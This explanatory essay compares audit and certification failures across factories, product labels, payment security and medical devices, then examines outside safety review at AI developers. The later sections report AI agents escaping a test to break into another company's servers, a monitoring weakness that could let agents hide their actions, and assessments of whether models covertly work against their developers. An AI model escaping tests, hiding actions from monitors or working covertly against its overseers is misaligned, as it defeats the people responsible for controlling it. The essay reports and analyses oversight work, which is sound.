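One possible reason is that many faults, such as too few emergency exits, are hard to hide or fix in a few weeks. A factory that falsifies its payroll may also keep the false version ready all year. Another is that the researchers counted every type of violation equally. The health and safety category alone had 28 items, including eight about toilets. An announced audit that found only an unmarked aisle would have the same count as an unannounced one that found only a child at a sewing machine. The small difference in counts is therefore weak evidence against surprise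 visits.

In another chapter, Palmarozzo studied audits of compliance with management system standards, a type that includes ISO 14001. Auditors recorded fewer violations when they worked remotely than when they went in person. The gap was smaller for teams with more past site visits and larger for teams of several auditors. She suggests that remote auditors find it harder to get the information they need to document a violation.

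### Records written for the auditor

Sampling can reveal false records only if a sceptical reader could tell them from true ones, and factories that expect an audit have an incentive to make this difficult. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University obtained audits that an unnamed auditing company had carried out between 2011 and 2017, and published his results in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*. *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* (2020), the research team's summary in The Conversation, reports that about 45% of 40,458 audits were unreliable, with the share over half in China and India.

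Those two countries supplied 78% of the audits, so the overall figure mostly reflects them. If more than half of their audits were unreliable, the share in the other 11 countries can't have been much above a quarter. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* gives an overall figure of 41% across 12 countries, so the exact share is uncertain.

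The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. In one case, the same audit company reached very different judgments about the same supplier in the same period. But the article in The Conversation does not explain how the team decided which audits were unreliable. If the auditors flagged suspicious records, the 45% figure is a minimum, because it leaves out any deception they missed. If the researchers classified audits partly by whether the reported hours looked too good, the finding that unreliable audits show shorter hours is circular.

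Other investigations describe the deception without measuring how common it is. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) collects evidence of efforts to hide labour violations from auditors in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Recruiters may hide abuses from the factory as well. For example, an auditor could read an accurate payroll, interview an honest manager and still miss an illegal fee that a recruiter charged a worker.

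According to AsiaGlobal Online, auditors who think a factory is misleading them have limited power to investigate, and auditors and the brands that hire them rarely face legal consequences for inaccurate results. Supply Chain Digest quotes a director of a British audit firm as saying that most audits are "not trying to find things out".

Certification audits of working conditions have attracted similar complaints. *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (Type Investigations, 2020) draws on interviews with dozens of auditors, consultants, managers and workers in India, where many garment factories hold certificates under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. Besides the conflict of interest over who pays for audits, the article describes a failure by the non-profit bodies that are supposed to supervise audit firms to hold them to account. Interviews like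 these can explain how audits go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

### When the number of findings falls

A record with few findings may come from a good factory or a weak audit, and a fall in findings over time is just as ambiguous. In the data from Short and colleagues, a factory's second audit recorded about 0.9 fewer violations than its first, the third 2.2 fewer and the fourth 2.8 fewer. They adjusted for returning auditors and for follow-up audits, which cover less. Those factors therefore can't fully explain the fall, but better concealment could.

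Short and colleagues, like Palmarozzo, treat an audit that records more violations as a better audit. That is reasonable when factories have so much to hide, but an auditor can also report too much. Short and colleagues cite research on government inspectors in which newcomers wrote up every trivial fault and experienced inspectors used more judgement. In their own data, the more experienced auditors recorded more violations, which makes it less likely that a high count just reflects fussiness.

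Some evidence suggests that the way buyers audit affects whether factories change. In a separate 2016 paper, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained, and more still when the buyer also signalled a cooperative approach. This evidence again comes from audits, but well-trained auditors should be harder to fool. If they find fewer violations over time, real improvement is a more likely explanation than it would be with untrained auditors.

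Palmarozzo found that suppliers were more likely to correct a violation when the brand auditing them bought a larger share of their output and when the brand had more alternative suppliers. Both findings fit the earlier argument that a factory changes its practice when exposure would cost it more than compliance.

But *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, Harvard Business School's summary of a study by Kuruvilla and three colleagues, points the other way. The study covered the Chinese suppliers of an apparel company and a home products retailer. Suppliers with higher audit scores from the buyer, or with a larger share of their production going to it, did not have fewer violations on wages, working hours, overtime pay or social security. The two results may differ because the studies counted different things. A supplier might clear a blocked exit in an afternoon to please its biggest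 customer, while paying overtime in full would cost it money every month.

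## Tests with planted faults and failures after certification

Audit files don't show what the auditors missed, but testers can find out by planting faults themselves. They apply for a certificate with a product or website that they know should fail, and see whether it passes.

### Certificates for imaginary products

ENERGY STAR is a voluntary US government label for products that use less energy than similar ones. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a test of the label by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO invented four manufacturers and 20 products. The manufacturers consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. The programme accepted all four as partners within two weeks. It certified 15 of the products, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

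One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system handled the application, and because the energy figures were plausible, officials thought nobody was likely to have read the description. Another was an air cleaner whose photograph on the manufacturer's website showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater. Officials questioned the figures for a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any on their list, but approved it after the fictitious manufacturer confirmed them by email.

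Very little of this was third-party certification. For 16 of the 20 products, the manufacturer only had to declare its own figures, and ENERGY STAR certified 14 of these products and rejected none. The other four needed confirmation from an outside body. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the designated testing organisation told them it had never tested the fan, and they rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. They approved the air cleaner because they accepted the manufacturer's word by email instead of asking the laboratory. The fourth product, a string of lights, was among those still awaiting a decision. The outside check worked both times officials are known to have insisted on it, but two cases are very few.

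GAO had written the applications to meet the efficiency requirements, so the test measured whether anyone would notice false claims. It did not cover checks on products already on sale. Manufacturers ran some of those checks by testing their rivals' appliances. Complaints from competitors had led the Department of Energy to question how LG tested its refrigerators, and the department later ordered LG to remove the label from some of them.

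Computer monitors had carried the Energy Star label since 1992, and GAO's imaginary monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Waters (2010), in *Energy Star program is under fire*, reported that the senator who had asked for the investigation planned to propose changes. The Environmental Protection Agency, which helps run the label, already planned to have independent laboratories test most kinds of product before certification. In 2011 it made independent certification a condition of the label.

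### An online shop with 35 flaws

Companies that certify payment security faced a harder test, because they had a working website to examine. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every shop that handles card details to meet a security standard. A shop can't easily refuse, because it must prove compliance to keep its account with its bank, but it chooses and pays its own certifier. Shops with fewer than a million transactions a year don't need an on-site audit. Instead, every quarter they fill in a questionnaire about their own security and have a scanning company probe their website from outside.

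Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass. Six companies scanned the shop, including four approved by the card industry's standards council. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the company insisted on, then had the shop scanned again. All six companies certified it with many of the flaws still in place.

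| Scanning company | Price | Approved | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. Company 4 uses company 1's scanning system, so its customers get the same scan for a sixth of the price, and the $250 service left fewer flaws in place than either. Shops would struggle to find this out, because some scanning companies forbid customers to publish test results. Rahaman and colleagues left out the companies' names for that reason. The two unapproved companies left the most flaws, but they consider the sample too small to conclude that approval makes a difference.

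The scans went wrong at every step of detection, from checking the right place to recognising a fault and failing the shop for it. Six of the 35 flaws concerned how the shop stored its data, such as keeping customers' card security codes, and no outside scan can detect these flaws. For them, a small shop's certificate depends on the shop's own answers to the questionnaire.

The scanners also missed flaws that they could reach. Each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, enough to show that it was probing for hidden weaknesses. Yet none found either of the two login forms into which an attacker could type database commands, and none reported that customers sent their passwords over an unencrypted connection.

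The shop's database was also open to the internet, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure. All six scanners detected this, but only two of the companies required the shop to fix it.

These failures need different remedies. Rahaman and colleagues also tried four general website scanners, which issue no certificates, on seven flaws that the certifying scanners had missed. Together, the four found two. A certifier that didn't depend on its clients would probably have missed most of those flaws too, so better tools would help more than independence. The open database didn't call for better tools, because four of the companies had already found it and let it pass.

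Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real websites that take card payments, using their own scanner, which tested for 17 of the flaws without disrupting the sites. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. Much of the 86% also comes from a single flaw that they rated as medium severity. About 63% of the sites loaded scripts from other servers without checking them for tampering.

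The results for individual flaws are more informative than the total because they suggest that websites may fix what the scanners insist on and little else. That would be a real but narrow change in practice. All six companies had made the test shop remove its default database password and its browsable directories, and none of the real sites had either flaw. None of the six had noticed the test shop's unencrypted passwords, and 14% of the real sites sent sensitive information unencrypted. This evidence is only suggestive, because another flaw that all six companies had insisted on fixing still turned up on 4% of the real sites, and Rahaman and colleagues had no uncertified sites to show how common each flaw would otherwise be.

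### A hip implant that should have failed

European law requires a certificate for medical devices such as artificial hips, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier, called a notified body. In 2012 undercover reporters for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and presented a nonexistent new hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries. The reporters had based it on a model that its maker had recalled, and their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a reprint of the *BMJ*'s press release, states that the hip still passed as having an acceptable design.

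It is less clear how many of the 14 would have certified it. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions provisional approval in Slovakia and later in the Czech Republic. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a news site about medical implants, only four of the 14 raised concerns, and the reporters submitted a full, paid application in Slovakia. Many of the other encounters seem to have been more like sales meetings than audits. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that a spokesman for SGS, one of the certifiers, said its technical review would have caught the problem. If SGS never received a full application, the test can't show whether its review would have done so.

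The sales meetings are still good evidence of how certifiers competed for customers. The certifiers advertised their prices, their speed and how often their clients passed, and quoted between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters that ITC was on the manufacturers' side and not the patients'. ITC later said it had complied with the law. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul where ITC's Korean partner all but guaranteed the hip access to the European market.

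The European Union passed stricter rules in 2017. The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* reports that the number of notified bodies fell from 81 to 56 as the new standards came in and national authorities did more checks on each other's certifiers. In another undercover test, according to Med-Tech News, a Dutch journalist convinced notified bodies that the netting from a bag of mandarin oranges was surgical mesh, which suggests that the fake hip was not an isolated lapse.

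### Certificates issued before disasters

After a fatal accident at a certified site, investigators and courts can reconstruct what the auditor had examined. These cases involve real faults rather than planted ones.

In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them inside. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA had used a local subcontractor for the audit.

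In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but it doesn't explain why so many people were unable to get out. A manager can unlock the doors for an announced visit and lock them again afterwards, so auditors need to visit unannounced to find them locked. Bars on the windows are much harder to hide. An auditor who walked through the building should have seen them, so catching that fault depends on auditors who will report what they see.

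In January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed, killing 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company separate from TÜV NORD, had declared the dam stable in 2018. The law required this declaration, so it was not a voluntary certificate, but the mine's owner, Vale, hired and paid the engineers who signed it.

The engineers signed even though they had calculated a safety factor of only 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. A factor of 1.09 means that the dam was only 9% stronger than the load on it, and a commonly recommended minimum was 1.3. In 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide and accused them of concealing the risk. The charges do not establish guilt, but the calculation alone shows that the engineers had examined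 the right risk and found a narrow margin, so the problem was not a lack of time or expertise in the inspection.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous author published accusations against Delve, an American startup that helps companies prepare for security audits. Its customers mostly wanted SOC 2 reports or certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. DeepDelver (2026) claims in *Delve* that the startup gave its customers invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms signed the reports without doing independent work. These claims have not been proved. The author writes as an employee of one of Delve's customers and worked with people from several others.

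Many of the claims rest on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to customers' audit reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors. In all 259 Type II reports, which cover a period of months, the auditor's conclusions were identical, including a sentence with a missing word.

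Delve denies the accusations. It says it doesn't issue reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions in them. It describes the allegedly invented evidence as standard templates and says customers can choose their own auditors. Chio (2026) wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven in May 2026. He runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in persuading readers that a SOC 2 report is not enough.

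Identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because auditors' opinions normally follow a standard form and two companies with the same controls could honestly receive much the same description. The shared mistakes suggest that the reports came from one template which nobody proofread, but an auditor can do real tests and write them up badly. The allegation that the conclusions existed before the period they covered had ended is more serious, because no auditor can know in March whether a control will work until June. If investigators confirmed the dates, that would show that at least those conclusions did not come from testing.

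DeepDelver's account of their own employer, a Delve customer, is partly a confession. According to DeepDelver, the platform supplied ready-made security policies, minutes of board meetings that never took place and a list of ten default risks. The employer knew the policies were inaccurate but adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them. If that is true, the employer knowingly took part in policy-practice decoupling and was not only a victim of it. The price also suggests that the employer was buying paperwork. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000 but came down to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a security test included, when the employer threatened to go to a competitor.

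Companies usually give a SOC 2 report privately to customers who ask for it. A customer who receives one report has nothing to compare it with, and so no reason to suspect that hundreds of others omit the same word. People noticed the similarities only when the leak let them compare the reports. A scheme that published its reports would let anyone do this, but it would also reveal more about each company's security.

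### From cases to rates

Individual cases show ways certification can fail. At Brumadinho, engineers calculated a narrow safety margin and still signed the dam's stability declaration. But such cases can't show how often certification fails in these ways, because courts and reporters rarely investigate a certified factory that didn't burn or a dam that didn't collapse.

A certification scheme that works can still look like a failure when judged by a collection of cases. For example, if 10 of 10,000 certified factories have a fatal fire in a given year, and 30 of 10,000 otherwise similar uncertified factories do, certification has prevented 20 fires. A newspaper that covers every fire at a certified factory will report the 10 that happened but not the 20 that were prevented, so its readers may conclude that the certificates are worthless.

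Evidence from disasters is also subject to hindsight, because investigators look for faults at the site and will usually find some. Barred windows may have been common in Karachi's garment factories. Their presence at Ali Enterprises shows that the certificate did not guarantee safe exits there, but not whether certified factories were less likely than others to have barred windows.

Tests with planted faults do produce rates, but people can easily mistake them for the rate they actually want. Of the 17 imaginary products on which ENERGY STAR reached a decision, it certified 15, or 88%. That does not mean that 88% of labelled products were frauds. If f is the share of applications that are false, and every honest application passes, then the share of false products among the certified ones is

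0.88f / (0.88f + 1 − f).

GAO's test measured how easily a false application could get through, but not how many manufacturers were submitting them. If 1% of applications are false, fewer than 1% of certified products will have been certified on false claims. If 30% are false, the figure is about 27%.

The people who run these tests also decide which faults to plant and whom to test. Rahaman and colleagues picked scanning companies that looked reputable and were within their budget, and a different set of flaws would have changed the scores. The Delve leak has an advantage because it seems to contain reports on hundreds of customers, whether or not anything had gone wrong at them. If the leak is genuine, it can show how common copied text was in reports on Delve's customers, but not in SOC 2 reports in general.

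None of this evidence shows what share of certified organisations don't meet the standard. Estimating that share requires re-examining a random sample of certified organisations, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did.

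## The record of outside review at AI developers

An AI developer can hold the same kinds of certificates as other companies. ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO 14001, is a standard for management systems, so it sets no limit on what a model may do. A SOC 2 report covers only the system the company chooses to describe.

Suppose a developer has passed both audits for its customer chatbot service. Customers can infer that somebody has assessed the chatbot's risks and that, for example, former staff can't open their conversations. They learn nothing about a more powerful model that the developer uses only internally, including whether it would hide its mistakes from the people supervising it. The developer could pass both audits honestly without knowing whether the model would do this.

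A few outside organisations have begun to examine such questions. They work under separate agreements with each developer and publish reports instead of certificates, so there is no common standard to pass and no scheme that could expel a developer. But as in voluntary certification, the developer invites the reviewer, has a large say in what it may see and can decline to invite it again.

### Four levels of assurance

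*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading outside reviews by how much confidence they justify. It calls a model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It defines a frontier AI audit as one that uses secure access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Most reviews so far have relied on public information and public products. When developers did open their records, outsiders rarely saw the contract terms, and the developers could strongly influence the review's timing, scope and publication.

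The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors depend more heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. They recommend that the companies with the most advanced models aim for this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

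Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its unreleased models do. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the monitoring policy and ask the security team whether they follow it. With more access, the auditor could compare the monitoring records with the records of what the models did. An auditor at the top would also have to confirm that the company hadn't kept some models off both sets of records, and nobody yet knows how to confirm that reliably.

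An ISO 14001 certificate lasts three years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

The levels are a proposal and don't show that a higher level catches more faults. Some of the authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which later signed agreements with OpenAI. The scale is still useful for comparing reviews, because it separates how much a reviewer saw from how much the reviewer had to take on trust.

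### Reviewing what a developer wrote about itself

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done much of the outside review at AI developers. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. The reports give Anthropic's argument about how dangerous its Claude models are, and METR assesses that argument.

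The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what readers would not see. But the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and they didn't think their methods would work against a developer that tried to game the review.

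METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. It published two versions of the review, the second of which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public risk report. This is some influence over a document, but readers can't easily tell whether a better account of a risk reflects better thinking or only better editing.

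These reviews partly resemble stage 1 of an ISO audit, in which the auditor mostly reads what the company has prepared. The reviewers are far more specialised and ask harder questions, but the company still supplies most of the evidence.

### Six days instead of two

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

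Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stayed only two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from incomplete records. The gaps may have been innocent, but reviewers who didn't know what a full set should contain might not have spotted them.

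OpenAI redacted confidential information from the published report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented. They said that no other information important to their conclusions was missing, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting reviewers after serious incidents had influenced their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

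This is an unusually frank account of the pressure that Strausz and others model, in which an auditor weighs an honest report against future business, which in this case was access. The two organisations may have made the right choice, since a slightly gentler report could be worth it if developers then allow ten more investigations. But readers who see only the published report can't judge how much gentler it became.

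### A trial of OpenAI's monitoring

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI also let METR and Redwood attack the system it uses to monitor its own agents. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to OpenAI's code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site, much as an ISO auditor usually has a company guide, and worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building.

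Reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several.

These trials tested practice more directly than a review of a risk report can. A working exploit shows that a safeguard fails, regardless of what is written in the company's policy, and the company's engineers can repeat the test. The trials are weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works overall, because the researchers were trying to defeat it and didn't measure how much misconduct it normally catches. OpenAI was also expanding the system while they worked, so the findings apply to the version in use up to 21 July.

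OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions on their own. Both organizations accepted these terms for the pilot but said they expected more openness in future.

### Promises of editorial freedom

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day to follow Anthropic and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon afterwards endorsed "editorial independence".

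Both companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Suggestions included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

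Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account didn't cover all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only the usual redaction of confidential information, not approval of the full text. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the private talks, but it also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

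Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

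METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards, but SecureBio currently lacks the freedom from editorial control that Amodei said evaluators should have.

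### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's announcement, "Our first phase of embedded assessments", and from Apollo Research's account of its own terms.

Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. Apollo will test four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to do this, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

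METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

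| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Four organisations at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code and documentation for the monitoring system, on OpenAI's devices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data, code and monitoring records, depending on the assessment |
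| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo may talk freely only with approved staff |
| Payment | METR takes no fees | METR takes no fees | METR takes no fees; Mowshowitz likens Goodfire's role to contract work |
| Publication | Broad summary; the full report went to OpenAI | METR decides, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports from Apollo; Goodfire will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
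| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose it | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |

The November agreements allow far more work than the summer pilot, which had two researchers for three weeks, or six person-weeks. Apollo's team of six would put in about 100 person-weeks over four months if all worked full time. Apollo is also allowed to tell readers when a redaction weakens its case, which METR and Redwood couldn't do on their own in the summary of their pilot.

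Critics compared the agreements with Altman's pledge instead. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but concluded they fell short of the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and President Trump, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

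OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. Her point has some merit, because an evaluator with access to the whole company may still spend four months examining the wrong things, while Apollo has four specific claims to support or refute.

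But the November terms don't give METR employee-like access. An ordinary employee can follow a lead into another team's work without first agreeing a scope. OpenAI chose which training run METR would examine, so a problem in a different run would fall outside the assessment, however good METR's methods are. Anthropic's terms come closer to what both companies promised, but they exclude model architecture, so METR still sees less than some employees do.

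### What employees may tell an assessor

Talking to staff is valuable mainly because it helps an auditor learn where to look. An engineer may know that a monitoring tool failed for a week in May, which an outsider could spend months without discovering. Under Apollo's terms, assessors contacted by an employee who isn't on the approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

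Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule is reasonable for publication, since it protects OpenAI against rumours and mistaken recollections and makes it formally responsible for whatever it confirms. The approved list does more harm, because it may stop Apollo from hearing about the problem at all.

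The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed different ones, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and evaluators would be open about limits on their access.

### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful about talking to outsiders. Around the start of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

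Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites the researchers' open letter as saying that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

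OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agrees with the letter that advanced models need to stay open to monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further.

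Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have a good case that it can't make in public, since companies usually keep personnel matters private. The researchers may be right that the stated reason was a pretext. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with it, so this hasn't happened, at least not in that form.

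The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. The three wrote that news of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If staff don't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal, the safe course is to say as little as possible to any assessor. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the case by publishing what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

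### Independence without fees

METR avoids the most familiar conflict of interest in certification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

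Refusing fees may leave part of the problem in place, because the companies still choose who reviews them. In the laboratory experiment on social audits, payment did not make participants lenient when the party under review had not chosen them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

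Anthropic's published conditions for a good evaluator include expertise, enough access and the freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that an evaluator must also hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic likens its arrangement with evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

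To reduce the risk of leaks, METR's team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction also makes it harder for METR to notice when one developer lacks a safeguard that another has. Noticing such gaps is one of the main advantages of using the same outside reviewer at several companies.

### Conclusions without the evidence

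A METR report of 5 November shows how redaction affects a reader's ability to check a finding. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This review began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

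METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. That alone doesn't prove that the pace doubled from one year to the next. If progress over the three years had been 40, 60 and 100 units, the third year would equal the first two combined but be only 1.7 times the second. METR may have had data that ruled this out, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates.

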